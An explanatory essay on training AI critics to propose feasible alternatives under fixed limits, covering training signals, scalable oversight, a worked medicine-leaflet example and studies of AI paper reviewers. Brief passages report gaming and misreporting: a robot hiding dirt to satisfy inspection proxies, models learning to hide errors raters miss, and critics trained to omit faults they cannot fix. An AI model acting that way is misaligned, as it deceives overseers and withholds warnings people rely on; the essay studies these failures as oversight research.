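# Training AI critics to propose feasible alternatives under fixed constraints

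## What an AI critic is and how one is trained

An AI critic is a language model that reads a task and a piece of work and writes down what is wrong with the work. A language model is a program that writes text, having learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. The work may be a summary, an essay, a research paper or computer code. Developers use critics to help people check work and to improve the models that produce it. Often the work has to stay within a word count, a budget or a deadline, and a critic may ask for an addition without saying what to remove to make room for it. A critic that proposes a feasible alternative describes a specific revision that stays within every limit.

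Besides the critic, there are two other roles, the actor and the judge. The actor is the model or person that wrote the work and revises it after reading the critique. The judge is the person or model that decides which version, critique or argument is better. One model can fill several roles, and in some of the research a single model writes, criticises and revises the draft.

### One round of draft, critique and revision

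A round starts with an instruction (x). The actor writes a draft (y₀), the critic writes a critique (c), and the actor, given the critique, writes a revision (y₁). *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) writes this as (x, y₀, c, y₁). The notation helps separate how good c seems to a reader from how much better y₁ is than y₀.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) give a small example in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. The instruction was to summarise the setting of a story about a quiet king who does every job himself and turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. The draft placed the story in a medieval kingdom and described the king and the narrator. The critique, a single sentence, was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. The revision added "in the video game Minecraft" to the opening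 sentence and kept nearly everything else. It was plainly better and only four words longer, at 50 words instead of 46. Nothing had to be dropped to make room, because summaries in that project could run to about ten sentences and this one had three.

That critique contained one critique item, which is a single criticism of one aspect of the work. Longer critiques contain many. In *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had their critics write each item in five parts: the location of the fault, a description of it, a suggestion for revision, the criterion it falls under and its severity. A suggestion for revision is close to a feasible alternative, but the five-part format doesn't require the revised text to fit a limit.

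### How a critique differs from a score

Many systems evaluate AI output without writing anything. A reward model reads a task and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how highly people would rate the answer. The number is enough to pick the better of two drafts, and it takes so little compute that it can be calculated millions of times. But an actor cannot tell from a low score that its summary left out the video game. Human comparisons also provide little information. Saunders and colleagues note that a person may spend several minutes comparing two answers and produce a single bit. A written critique contains far more information, but somebody has to check whether it is true.

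The word "critic" can mislead because it has an older meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things and receives rewards. "Actor-critic" methods pair an actor with a critic that only predicts a number and does not write sentences or find particular faults. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the version for language models, in which the actor is the model that writes and the critic estimates the reward the text is likely to earn.

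A written critique makes claims, so we can count how many are correct. Precision is the share of critique items that are sound. Recall is the share of the work's real faults that the critic catches. Suppose an essay has ten faults and a critic writes eight items, six of which each describe a different real fault. Its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. Commercial code reviewers now score in about that range. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 75% of the comments from the middle tier of GitHub's reviewer pointed to real issues, and that GitHub estimated this tier caught 61% of the issues in its tests. The most thorough tier caught 67%, but a smaller share of its comments were sound.

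A critic that lists every fault it can think of will catch more real faults but also raise more false alarms. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI gave up some recall for precision in its own code reviewer, reasoning that programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. For the automatic checks it runs while training code-writing models, OpenAI tolerates more false alarms so as to miss fewer faults.

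Recall is the harder of the two to measure because it requires a complete list of the faults, and no such list exists for an essay or a summary. Researchers work around this by planting faults and counting how many the critic finds. Neither measure accounts for whether the actor can act on a criticism. For example, "The summary should mention the video game" is equally valid whether the summary has three hundred words to spare or none.

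### Three sources of training signal

An ordinary language model will criticise a text on request. To train it to criticise well, developers need a signal that distinguishes good critiques from bad ones.

Human-written critiques are the simplest training signal. People read drafts and write down the faults, and supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce those critiques when given those drafts. This method needs many examples, and it does little to take the critic beyond the people it imitates. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic this way and thought it was unlikely to write any critique that a human labeler would not have written.

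Human ratings take less work, since people only have to say which of several critiques is better. Collecting a rating for every critique the model writes in training would still be too slow, so developers train a reward model on the ratings they have and use it in place of the raters. In reinforcement learning, the critic writes critiques, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring critiques more likely. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic of computer code, this way in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. A critic trained on ratings learns to write what raters reward, so if they like a confident list of missing points, it will learn to write one.

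The third signal is the quality of the revision. The actor revises its draft using the critique, a judge scores both versions, and the critic's reward depends on the revision gain, which is the quality of the revised work minus the quality of the original. Lan and colleagues used revisions to check which of two critiques should be preferred, and *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) trains a critic on whether the agent it advises succeeds at its task. Someone or something must still judge the revised work, but the judge now assesses the critique's effects rather than the critique itself. This is a considerable advantage for work under a fixed limit, because a critique that leads the actor over the word count gets no reward if the judge enforces it.

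### Why researchers wanted critics

This research grew out of a worry about supervision. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of open research problems, illustrates it with a robot that cleans an office. The robot should leave the office in a state that would please its user after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody can inspect for hours after every training run, so the designers rely on signs that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The paper points out that a system trained on those signs may learn only to satisfy them, for example by hiding the dirt. Scalable oversight is the paper's name for the problem of training a system well with only a small amount of careful supervision.

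As language models improved, researchers shifted their focus from the supervisor's time to the supervisor's ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". A person who cannot find the error in a long program will rate the program highly, and a model trained on such ratings learns to write programs whose errors people miss.

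Using critics assumes that checking a criticism is easier than finding the fault unaided. This is reasonable for code, where a reader can confirm a bug in a minute once someone has pointed to the line. It holds less well for something like a proposal for dealing with climate change, an example from Saunders and colleagues, where any serious criticism may raise economic questions as hard as the original one. Criticisms under a fixed limit may share some of this difficulty. A reader can confirm with a quick search that a report omits a topic, but has to consider the whole report to confirm that the topic deserves its place more than something already there.

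### The 2022 experiments

Recent critics take much of their design from 2022 work by Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI. McAleese's team, for example, adopted the basic scheme directly. Saunders's team chose the task of summarising one aspect of a short story, encyclopedia entry or news article. Paid labelers wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries on over 2,000 passages. They then criticised model-written summaries, with instructions to be specific and to raise one issue at a time. They graded each critique on a four-step scale from minor to critical and labelled its type as coverage (relevant information is missing), accuracy, coherence or other. The team trained one model on all the tasks together so that the critic would be as capable as the writer it was criticising.

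In the main experiment, labelers had to find as many faults as they could in a summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click. The assisted labelers found about 50% more faults. On summaries that the model itself had written, assistance raised the share in which labelers found something to criticise from 54% to 78% and lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

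More criticism is not necessarily better, because people who see eight suggestions may accept bad ones. To test for this, the team had some labelers write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Readers caught the hidden flaw 45% of the time with assistance and 27% without. The writers of those summaries also judged readers' other criticisms and considered 71% of them valid with assistance and 73% without, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest. This is the most convincing result in the paper because it does not depend on readers' opinions of their own findings.

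The results on revision were weaker. Only large models improved their summaries when given a critique, and revising with a critique beat revising without one only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful. Writing several revisions without a critique and keeping the best seemed to work at least as well for the same computing power. Models were also better at detecting that a summary had flaws than at stating a flaw that people would accept, and the gap did not appear to shrink in larger models.

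The experiments have clear limits. Judging a summary took people ten minutes at most, so the task was not beyond human ability, and the labelers came from the same pool that had written the training data. The kind of fault that the critic found matters most here. Most of its critiques were about coverage, and its help most increased the number of minor faults that people found. A summary leaves out most of its source by design, so there is always something more it could mention. The labelers recorded whether an omission was real and how severe it was, but not what the summary should have cut to make room for the missing material.

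### Critics in use, and a text with no room

By 2026 critics had become ordinary working tools. The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence added an AI review to the human reviews of 22,977 papers, which King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, call the largest such deployment to date. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, reports that on the team behind Anthropic's coding tool, an AI reviewer checks most changes before a person looks at them. There is less public evidence of critics being used in model training. In *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI announced that it was starting work to give critics to the people who rate its models' answers, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight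 protocols in production.

Journals commonly require authors to reply to every point in a review, whether a person or an AI wrote it. *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026) describes an AI review with more than thirty points. Suppose one point, about a medical paper, is "The abstract should mention that the trial excluded patients over 75." The remark is true, and a doctor might well want to know this, but the abstract is already at the journal's limit of 250 words. To add the five words "We excluded patients over 75", the authors would have to cut five others, and the candidates are the dose, the length of the follow-up and the margin of error on the main result. The reviewer has not said whether any of these matters less than the age limit, or which.

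## What a fixed limit does to a criticism

The reviewer is right that the abstract doesn't mention patients over 75, but mentioning them wouldn't necessarily improve it, because the abstract has no words to spare and the writer would have to cut something else. If there were room, a reader could treat the omission as reason enough to mention them.

### Slack, feasible alternatives and trades

A fixed limit is a constraint that the actor may not break, such as a word count, a sum of money or a deadline. Write L for the limit and u(y) for the amount of it that the work y uses. The slack s is the part not yet used:

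s = L − u(y)

An abstract of 230 words under a limit of 250 has 20 words of slack. A limit with no slack is binding. Many works have several limits, each with its own slack, so a grant application may have pages to spare but no room left in its budget.

A feasible alternative to y is a specific changed version, y′, that still meets every fixed limit. It is specific if two people who followed the critic's description would produce much the same text. "Say more about safety and tighten the rest" is not specific. The trade is whatever y′ removes, shortens or weakens so that what it adds fits within the limits. For example, a research team that needs money for a second survey might weaken the first by interviewing 1,500 people instead of 2,000.

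A feasible alternative can still be a bad idea. Cutting the main result to make room for the age limit would keep the abstract within 250 words but ruin it. So the alternative also has to be worth more than the original, V(y′) > V(y), where V is the value of the whole work to the people it is for.

*Must Criticism Be Constructive?* (Geuss, 2012) draws distinctions close to these definitions. Geuss imagines his own aunt being killed by a surgeon in a routine operation. He can say what is wrong, which is that she is dead and ought not to be, but he may not be able to describe what would have had to be medically true for her to survive, still less tell the surgeon how to operate. A feasible alternative corresponds to the description of what would have been better, but it must stay within the fixed limits. For a short text, it is also nearly a set of instructions, since the actor can paste in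 the revised paragraph. Geuss requires a constructive suggestion to be a possible substitute for the existing thing and better than it, which matches feasibility and V(y′) > V(y).

### "X is missing" and "the work would be better with X"

A critic who says the work would be better with X is claiming that some feasible version includes X and is better than the current one.

Suppose X takes up a words and adds v(X) in value. The first s words fit into the slack, and the actor has to free the other a − s. Let c(r) be the smallest loss of value at which the actor can free r words, with c(r) = 0 when r is zero or less. The work would be better with X exactly when

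v(X) > c(a − s)

If there is enough slack, the right-hand side is zero and anything of any value is worth adding, so a critic who finds a relevant omission has also found an improvement. If the limit binds, the right-hand side is c(a), and X has to be worth more than the least valuable thing the actor could give up to make room for it.

This inequality is easier to prove than to refute. One trade that loses less value than v(X) is enough to show that the work would be better with X, even if another trade would lose less. Refuting the inequality requires ruling out every trade.

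Economists call the value lost per unit of room freed, here c(r)/r, the shadow price. An addition is worth making only if it adds more value per unit of room than that. The shadow price tends to rise as the actor uses up the cuts that lose little value.

### A medicine leaflet with no room left

Suppose a medicine leaflet may contain 300 words and has four sections. The points stand for each section's value to patients.

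| Section | Words | Points | Points per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing | 90 | 30 | 0.33 |
| Side effects | 80 | 16 | 0.20 |
| History of the drug | 70 | 5 | 0.07 |
| Storage | 60 | 6 | 0.10 |

The leaflet uses all 300 words and is worth 57 points. The writer can shorten the sections on dosing, side effects and history once each. Each cut saves 20 words and loses 1 point. The storage section is already as short as it can be.

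A critic notices that the leaflet has no warning about interactions with other drugs. The warning would take 60 words and be worth 8 points. The omission is real, but adding the warning alone would bring the leaflet to 360 words, so the writer has to free at least 60. These are the main ways to do it:

| What the writer gives up | Words freed | Points lost | Net change with the warning added |
|---|---|---|---|
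| The dosing section | 90 | 30 | −22 |
| The side effects section | 80 | 16 | −8 |
| The storage section | 60 | 6 | +2 |
| The history section | 70 | 5 | +3 |
| 20 words each from dosing, side effects and history | 60 | 3 | +5 |

The leaflet would be better with the warning, as any one of the last three trades shows. The three shortenings are the best choice and bring the leaflet to 62 points. But a writer who is told only that the warning is missing might make any of these trades. Replacing the side effects with the warning could seem natural, since both are about harm, but it would leave the leaflet 8 points worse than before.

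The shadow price here is 3 points for 60 words, or 0.05 points per word. The warning is worth 8 points for its 60 words, or about 0.13 per word, which is well above the shadow price. Raising the limit to 360 words gives the same shadow price. The leaflet could then include the warning and keep every section at full length, for 65 points, which is 3 more than the 62 points of the best 300-word version.

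The leaflet also omits the trials in which researchers tested the drug. A note on them would take 50 words and be worth 2 points, or 0.04 per word, which is below the shadow price. The least damaging cuts are three shortenings of 20 words each, and the writer would need all three to fit the note in, losing 3 points to gain 2. Every other trade would lose more. The omission is real and relevant to patients, but no trade makes the note worth adding. Once the warning is in, the trade is even worse, because the three shortenings have been used and the least valuable 50 words left are the rest of the history section, which is worth 4 points.

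Asking for both additions at once can hide this. The writer could drop the history section, shorten dosing and side effects, and add both the warning and the note. The result fits in 300 words and is worth 60 points, 3 more than the original. But the leaflet with only the warning is worth 62, so adding the note lowers the value by 2 points even though the combined revision beats the original. Judging each critique item separately is therefore safer.

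The example assumes that each passage's value does not depend on the others. Geuss calls it an illusion that people can swap things one at a time without regard to context. Chopsticks can replace a knife, fork and spoon for a plate of rice but not for a bowl of soup. Suppose the leaflet's warning tells patients to watch for the symptoms listed under side effects. Cutting those symptoms to shorten the side effects section would then lose much more than 1 point. In real documents, adding up the points for each section is a way to find promising trades, but somebody still has to compare the two whole versions. They can judge which is better without assigning points.

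Critics can also misjudge the harm a cut would do. *Making Usability Recommendations Useful and Usable* (Molich, Jeffries and Dumas, 2007) examines reports by 17 professional teams that had each looked for faults in a New York hotel's booking page. One room type on the page was named "Run_Of_House", which is hotel jargon for a room that the hotel picks on arrival. Guests did not understand it, and one team, considering only the option's value to guests, recommended removing it. The recommendation got 5 out of 5 for clarity but only 1 out of 5 for usefulness, because the option might matter to the hotel's business.

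### Three hard cases

Many works have some slack left, which makes the definitions simple to apply. If the leaflet's limit were 360 words, the warning would fit without cuts, so the trade would be empty. If the limit were 320, the writer would need to free only 40 more words, and two shortenings would give a net gain of 6.

But filling the slack with one addition can take room that a better one needs. Suppose again that the limit is 360 words, and a critic proposes adding the note on trials. The note fits into the slack and raises the leaflet from 57 points to 59, so the proposal is feasible and an improvement. But the warning needs the same room, and using the slack for the warning alone gives 65 points. Including both forces the writer to make all three shortenings and gives 64. Comparing a proposal with the current draft can therefore show that it is an improvement, but not that it is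 the best use of the room.

In other cases the limit itself is the mistake. Suppose the publisher chose 300 words to fit a small box that the manufacturer no longer uses. "Make the leaflet longer" may be excellent advice for the publisher, but it is not a feasible alternative for the writer, who can't change the limit. Geuss calls the person a criticism addresses the target-agent, and both what counts as constructive and what counts as fixed depend on what that person can realistically change. A critic who objects to the limit should therefore address whoever set it, and can use the shadow price to say what a change would bring. Here the publisher would compare 3 points with the cost of a longer leaflet.

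In the hotel study, one team complained that the booking page lacked options such as allergy rooms and non-smoking rooms, and proposed making space for them by removing the hotel's logo, among other things. Molich and colleagues thought the hotel was unlikely to give up its logo, and they rated the recommendation 2 out of 5 for usefulness. They allow an evaluator to challenge a business constraint if the problem is serious, but the evaluator must show an understanding of the constraint and explain why solutions within it won't work, which the team did not do. By this standard, the demand for more words in the leaflet would be considerably weaker, because the three shortenings already make room for the warning. Such a demand is much stronger when no version can meet all the requirements.

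The definitions work least well when a fault is so serious that the work should not be published at all. Suppose the leaflet gives a dose ten times too high, and nobody can confirm the right dose before printing. The leaflet could lead to overdoses, so its value is negative, and printing nothing, which scores zero, would be better. Printing nothing would meet the 300-word limit, but the publisher may also have a deadline or a duty to supply a leaflet with every box, and printing nothing would break those limits. "Do not print this" would then not be a feasible alternative under the definition, but it would still be the right advice. A critic therefore needs to be free to recommend withholding a work, whatever limits that would break.

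### The argument that a critic must name an alternative

Many people think a critic with no alternative should say nothing. Art of Manliness' *Never Criticize Without Offering an Alternative* (2021) describes how General Eisenhower, during the Second World War, refused to accept disagreement with a plan from an officer who had nothing better to propose. It also suggests that people who object without a proposal often imagine, perhaps unconsciously, an option with no trade-offs. A complaint that a full page leaves something out fits this description well.

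The argument for work under a binding limit has five premises:

1. The actor can choose only among versions that each leave something out.
2. A criticism is useful only if it helps the actor choose a better version.
3. It can help with that only if it identifies what the better version gives up.
4. The critic can work out what to give up at a reasonable cost.
5. A critic should not spend the actor's time on criticism that is not useful.

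It follows that the critic should name a feasible alternative or keep quiet.

Some of the best evidence in favour comes from software developers who received both problem reports and redesign proposals. *Input from usability evaluation in the form of problems and redesigns* (Frøkjær and Hornbæk, 2004) describes a study in which students looked for faults in a large Danish job site, and most of them also proposed redesigns of parts of it. One complaint was that the search results did not show where in an advertisement the search words appeared. A developer replied that showing this would mean losing the advertisement's layout, which would cause problems too, and asked, "what is the solution to that problem". He added that a problem with one design does not make the other design better. The complaint identified a missing feature without showing that the site would be better with it.

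Frøkjær and Hornbæk (2005) also reported in *Comparing usability problems and redesign proposals as input to practical systems development* that the developers rated the redesigns as more useful in their work than the descriptions of problems. The study covered only a handful of developers at one company, and the ratings may partly reflect the extra effort put into the redesigns, each of which could include a page of explanation and two pages of illustrations. In *Exploring the value of usability feedback formats* (2009), three developers rated redesign proposals above plain lists of problems before they started work, but their ratings of the formats no longer differed significantly after they had worked with the feedback for some time. Three people are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern suggests that an alternative helps most early on, when it explains the problem and convinces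 the developer that it is real.

Another reason to demand the trade is that critics may not think of cuts unless prompted. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (2021) reports eight experiments in which people had to improve something. They were less likely to spot a helpful removal when the task did not prompt them to consider one.

Some language models have shown a similar habit. In *More is More*, Santagata and De Nobili (2024) asked models to make two toy towers, one of five bricks and one of four, equal using the fewest pieces. Adding one brick works as well as removing one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a brick all 1,000 times and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 76% of its valid answers, but Llama 3.1 70B removed a brick 98% of the time. These models are well out of date, and they differ too much to support a general rule about language models. Still, the results make it sensible to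 ask a critic explicitly for something to cut.

The first premise is true by the definition of a binding limit, but the third is too strong. Suppose the leaflet's critic reports only that the warning is missing and that it matters about half as much as the whole side effects section. The writer probably knows which sentences are padding and can find the cuts alone. The writer lacked only the value of the warning, which the critic has supplied. The second and fifth premises also consider only the actor. A regulator deciding whether to approve the leaflet would want to know that the warning is missing, even if nobody had worked out how to fit it in.

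### Faults that nobody can repair

The most direct objection to requiring an alternative is that some real faults have no known remedy. A mathematician who finds that one step of a proof does not follow has shown that the proof fails, even if she has no idea how to prove the theorem. The argument for naming an alternative depends on additions competing for limited room, so it does not apply to errors like this, which are faults whatever the alternatives are.

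Many errors are easy to repair. A false sentence in the history section can be deleted, which frees words. Errors are harder to repair when they affect something the work needs, such as a dose. Frøkjær and Hornbæk note a similar difficulty in design, where sometimes no design removes a usability problem because the necessary changes conflict with other requirements or would be extremely complex. They take this partly as a point against reports that only list problems, since designers may waste time on problems they cannot solve. But a team that doesn't know about a problem cannot decide whether to live with it, warn users about it or drop the feature.

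### Warnings that go unsaid

A second objection is that the demand for an alternative can silence people. Geuss thinks it often shifts the burden of proof onto the critic. In his example, a critic accuses the directors of the oil company BP of wasting resources and polluting, and the directors reply that the market would bankrupt them if they changed course and that Shell would take their place. The criticism then doesn't count as "constructive", because the directors have decided what they can reasonably be expected to change. According to a review of Geuss's book *A World Without Why* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he sees the demand as repressive and intended to head off radical criticism. He is more moderate in the lecture, where he accepts that the demand can be a laudable reminder to ask what is to be done, and concludes that nobody can settle in advance whether it is appropriate.

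Workplace research gives some reason to worry about anything that makes warnings harder to give, because giving them already puts people at a disadvantage. NC State's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line* (2025) describes two studies in which leaders were less likely to empower followers who raised concerns about decisions. According to University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee manager relationships*, earlier research found that pointing out problems can threaten a manager's ego and may lower the employee's evaluation. Neither page reports a test of whether requiring alternatives makes people speak up less, but it plausibly would, since it adds work to something already risky.

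Hospital incident reporting shows how much information such a rule could exclude. Staff report incidents that harmed patients or could have done so. According to *Analysis of health care professionals' incident reports on medical devices in Croatia*, the purpose of a report is to trigger an investigation, and it needs only enough information for that. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites a study in which only 3% of reported incidents had a written recommendation for preventing a repeat, even after staff had processed the reports. If hospitals accepted reports only from people who already knew the remedy, they would presumably lose most of them.

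But hospital managers in *Experiences from ten years of incident reporting in health care* said that people lose the motivation to report when nothing improves as a result. A coordinator who handles the reports called finding a remedy "the tricky part". So somebody has to look for remedies if the warnings are to continue, though it doesn't have to be the person who gave the warning.

Training can discourage a language model from reporting problems, much as a hostile manager can discourage employees. If a critic earns a reward only when it supplies a working alternative, training will make it less likely to mention the faults it cannot fix, which may include the most serious ones.

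### Finding a fault and repairing it

The hotel study gives good evidence that finding faults and repairing them are different skills. Molich and colleagues chose the six problems that at least ten of the 17 teams had reported, so there was little doubt that the problems were real. The teams averaged 15 years of experience. The three authors gave each recommendation two scores from 1 to 5, one for whether the idea would solve the problem and one for whether it told the developers clearly what to do. Of the 81 recommendations they could score, only 14 (17%) got at least 4 on both scales, and eight of the teams had none that did.

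These scores are the authors' own judgments. Nobody tested the proposed changes on users, and the website's developers were not available to say which were practical. The authors also disagreed a lot at first and reached consensus on only 79% of the ratings after three rounds of discussion. Still, the gap is very large. If problems could be reported only with a good fix, the hotel would have lost 67 of the 81 comments, all of them about real problems. It would have received no comments about one problem, the lack of an obvious way for guests to ask for a non-smoking room, because the best recommendation for this scored only 3.7 for usefulness.

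Proposing repairs also takes time. Frøkjær and Hornbæk's students were told to spend eight to ten hours evaluating the job site and reporting its faults, and about ten more producing three redesigns. At that rate, an evaluator who had to propose a redesign for every fault would report far fewer faults.

### Asking for the alternative separately

One reply to these objections is to ask for the criticism and the alternative separately. The critic first reports the fault and how serious it is. It is then asked for a feasible alternative, and "none found" is an acceptable answer. Developers seem to want this arrangement. All the developers Frøkjær and Hornbæk interviewed wanted both problems and redesigns. Descriptions of problems helped them set priorities, while redesigns gave them ideas for fixing problems they already knew about.

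*Managerial practices that promote voice and taking charge among frontline workers* (Toffel, Adler-Milstein and Singer, 2010) treats voicing concerns and taking charge as two forms of speaking up, and provides some evidence that organisation-wide campaigns can encourage both.

The hotel study tested something close to this arrangement. Its instructions asked the teams to suggest a solution only if they were reasonably sure that it would make the page easier to use. Yet 67 of the 84 comments contained an explicit recommendation, another 12 implied one, and only three contained none. The teams made suggestions even when they were unsure. Molich and colleagues suggest that evaluators see proposing a solution as an important part of their service. An AI critic given a space for an alternative may well do the same, so permission to leave it blank is probably not enough. Developers also need to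 score critiques so that a bad alternative counts against the critic more than an honest "none found" does.

The order of the two questions also matters. If a critic looks for faults and repairs at the same time, the repairs can affect which faults it reports. The Croatian analysis cites a study in which health care professionals usually did not report a safety problem if it could be fixed, so nobody else could learn from it. A critic that has to repair every fault it reports might instead leave out the ones it can't fix. The simplest protection is to have the critic finish listing faults before anyone asks for alternatives. A different model could then propose the alternatives, which would also help if one model is good at finding faults and another at repairing them.

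The reply does give up one advantage of the strict rule, because a critic may still send thirty true omission complaints with no trades, and the actor will have to work out what to cut to make room for each missing item. Requiring an estimate of how much each omission matters would reduce the work, since the actor could begin with the warning worth 8 points and leave the note worth 2 until last. A critic that has found no trade can report that X is missing and how much it matters, but it should not claim that the work would be better with X, because that depends on what would have to be removed. Limiting the claim in this way also answers much of Geuss's worry about the burden of proof, since a person who only reports a fault doesn't have to prove anything about alternatives.

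A critic working this way would report two omissions from the leaflet. It would value the warning at 8 points and propose cutting 20 words each from dosing, side effects and history to make room for it. It would value the note at 2 points and say that it had found no trade worth making.

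## Complaints about omissions and unrealistic demands

The leaflet's critic had an easy job because it knew what each passage was worth. Critics of real work usually know much less. They may overlook a passage that is already there, or ask for something that the actor cannot afford. An omission complaint, which is a critique item saying that something is missing, can therefore turn out in three ways:

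| What the actor finds | What the critic needed to know | What the actor should do |
|---|---|---|
| The material is already in the work | What the work contains | Nothing, or make the material easier to find |
| The material is missing, but it is out of scope or would cost more than it adds | What the addition would cost the actor | Leave it out, and perhaps admit the gap |
| The material is missing and is worth more than something the actor could give up | The cost, and the value of the whole work with and without the addition | Make the trade |

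A critic can word all three complaints the same way, and searching the work catches only those about material that is already there. If the critic asks for an experiment, meeting the request mostly takes months and money rather than words.

### Scientists rate 2,960 criticisms

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviews one criticism at a time. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. The papers covered the physical, biological and health sciences. The team chose papers whose human reviews and original manuscripts were public, so the AI reviewers could read the same version the human reviewers had read.

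The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which stronger models have since replaced. Each could open the manuscript, the supplementary files, the figures and the authors' code, and could search the web except for the publisher's sites, where it might have found the published paper or its reviews.

A scientist from the paper's subfield first decided whether each item was correct, meaning that the problem existed and the reviewer had stated it clearly. The scientist then scored each correct item for significance, giving it 0 if the review would be better without it, 1 if it was marginal (a typo, for example) and 2 if fixing the problem would meaningfully improve the paper. For items that scored at least 1, the scientist also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. Items that scored 2 and had enough evidence counted as "fully positive". The scientists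 also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

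All three AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms tended to matter more. On the fully positive measure, only GPT-5.2 had a statistically significant lead over the top-rated human.

The AI reviewers could raise at most five items per paper, while the humans had no limit. AI reviews averaged 4.2 items and human reviews 8.8, with one human listing 72. Kim and colleagues describe the cap as a stricter bar for the AI reviewers, but it may also have helped them, because a reviewer limited to five points will leave out typos, while a human who lists every small problem lowers their own average quality. The top-rated humans received 544 fully positive ratings, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2, so they still gave authors about twice as many good criticisms. The cap may have little effect on quality, though, since a newer model's share of sound items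 did not fall when the cap rose from five to fifteen on the team's later benchmark.

A cap like this makes the critic decide which faults matter most, but it doesn't limit how much work each request involves, so all five could still be infeasible. The significance score doesn't account for that work either. It measures only how much the paper would gain if the authors fixed the problem, so a request for a two-year experiment could get full marks. The 60% for GPT-5.2 is therefore not the share of its criticisms that the authors should have acted on.

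Second scientists independently rated 908 of the items, on 27 of the papers. The two raters agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time and on evidence 88.0% of the time, but on significance only 59.9% of the time. The first two figures are inflated because most items passed. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.28 for correctness. This implies that raters assigning verdicts at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 80% of the time. Kim's team prefers Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided verdicts and gives 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance. The low agreement on significance makes omission complaints hard to judge, since whether a missing item deserves space depends on how much it matters.

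### What the experts objected to

The scientists could also comment freely. Kim's team found 260 comments that described a specific weakness of the AI reviewers and sorted them into 16 categories. These were the five largest:

| Weakness of the AI reviewers | Comments |
|---|---|
| Ignoring what is normal in the field | 54 |
| Over-harsh, out-of-scope or unrealistic demands | 46 |
| Saying that material is missing when it is there | 37 |
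| The three AI reviewers repeating one another | 28 |
| Vague, wordy or without a recommendation | 24 |

The counts show which problems the experts noticed most, but they are not error rates, because commenting on an item was optional. They also don't show that human reviewers do better, since the team counted only comments about the AI reviewers.

The clearest mistakes are complaints that a paper omits something it contains. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on air pollution had not corrected for a known bias in climate models. An expert replied that lines 489 to 496 described the correction. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to the limited amount of text a model can hold at once. When an AI reviewer has read too many files, it summarises them and loses details. This doesn't seem to explain every case. Gemini 3.0 Pro reported that a paper on magnetic resonance imaging didn't describe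 its imaging methods. The paper did describe them, but not under a separate heading, and the model seems to have relied on headings instead of reading the text. The paper's authors could still learn from this error, because a human reader in a hurry might make it too.

The comments about field norms mostly concern criticisms that are true by general standards. GPT-5.2 said that a particle physics paper should provide the details outsiders would need to reproduce its result. The expert agreed that the details were missing, but explained that the physics laboratory CERN keeps them internally and does not expect authors to release them. An outsider might reasonably want CERN to change this practice, but that criticism should be directed at CERN, just as a complaint about the leaflet's word limit should be directed at the publisher.

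Repetition can make a demand look more important than it is. When two AI reviewers assessed the same paper, about 21% of the pairs of items from their reviews made the same criticism, compared with about 3% for two humans. An author who gets the same request from three AI reviewers should not treat it as three independent opinions.

A criticism without a recommendation leaves the author to work out what to give up to fix the problem. Gemini 3.0 Pro found a real inconsistency in a paper on farming and biodiversity, which had applied a model of whole landscapes as if it described single fields. The expert objected that the review suggested no way to address it. Kim and colleagues list three options that would take very different amounts of work: redo the projection, narrow the claim, or show the results under both interpretations.

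### A request that would double the lab work

One of the unrealistic demands concerned a study of how bacterial communities resist invaders. The researchers grew each community for six days, introduced an invading species and continued for another six days while regularly adding small numbers of every species, including the invader. GPT-5.2 objected that an invader might succeed because it kept arriving, not because the community was easy to invade. It pointed out that the paper had no parallel experiment in which the invader arrived only once.

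GPT-5.2 described the design correctly, and the experiment was missing. But Kim and colleagues estimate that running it would have roughly doubled the lab work. The expert called the criticism too harsh because the authors had not claimed that their result was universal.

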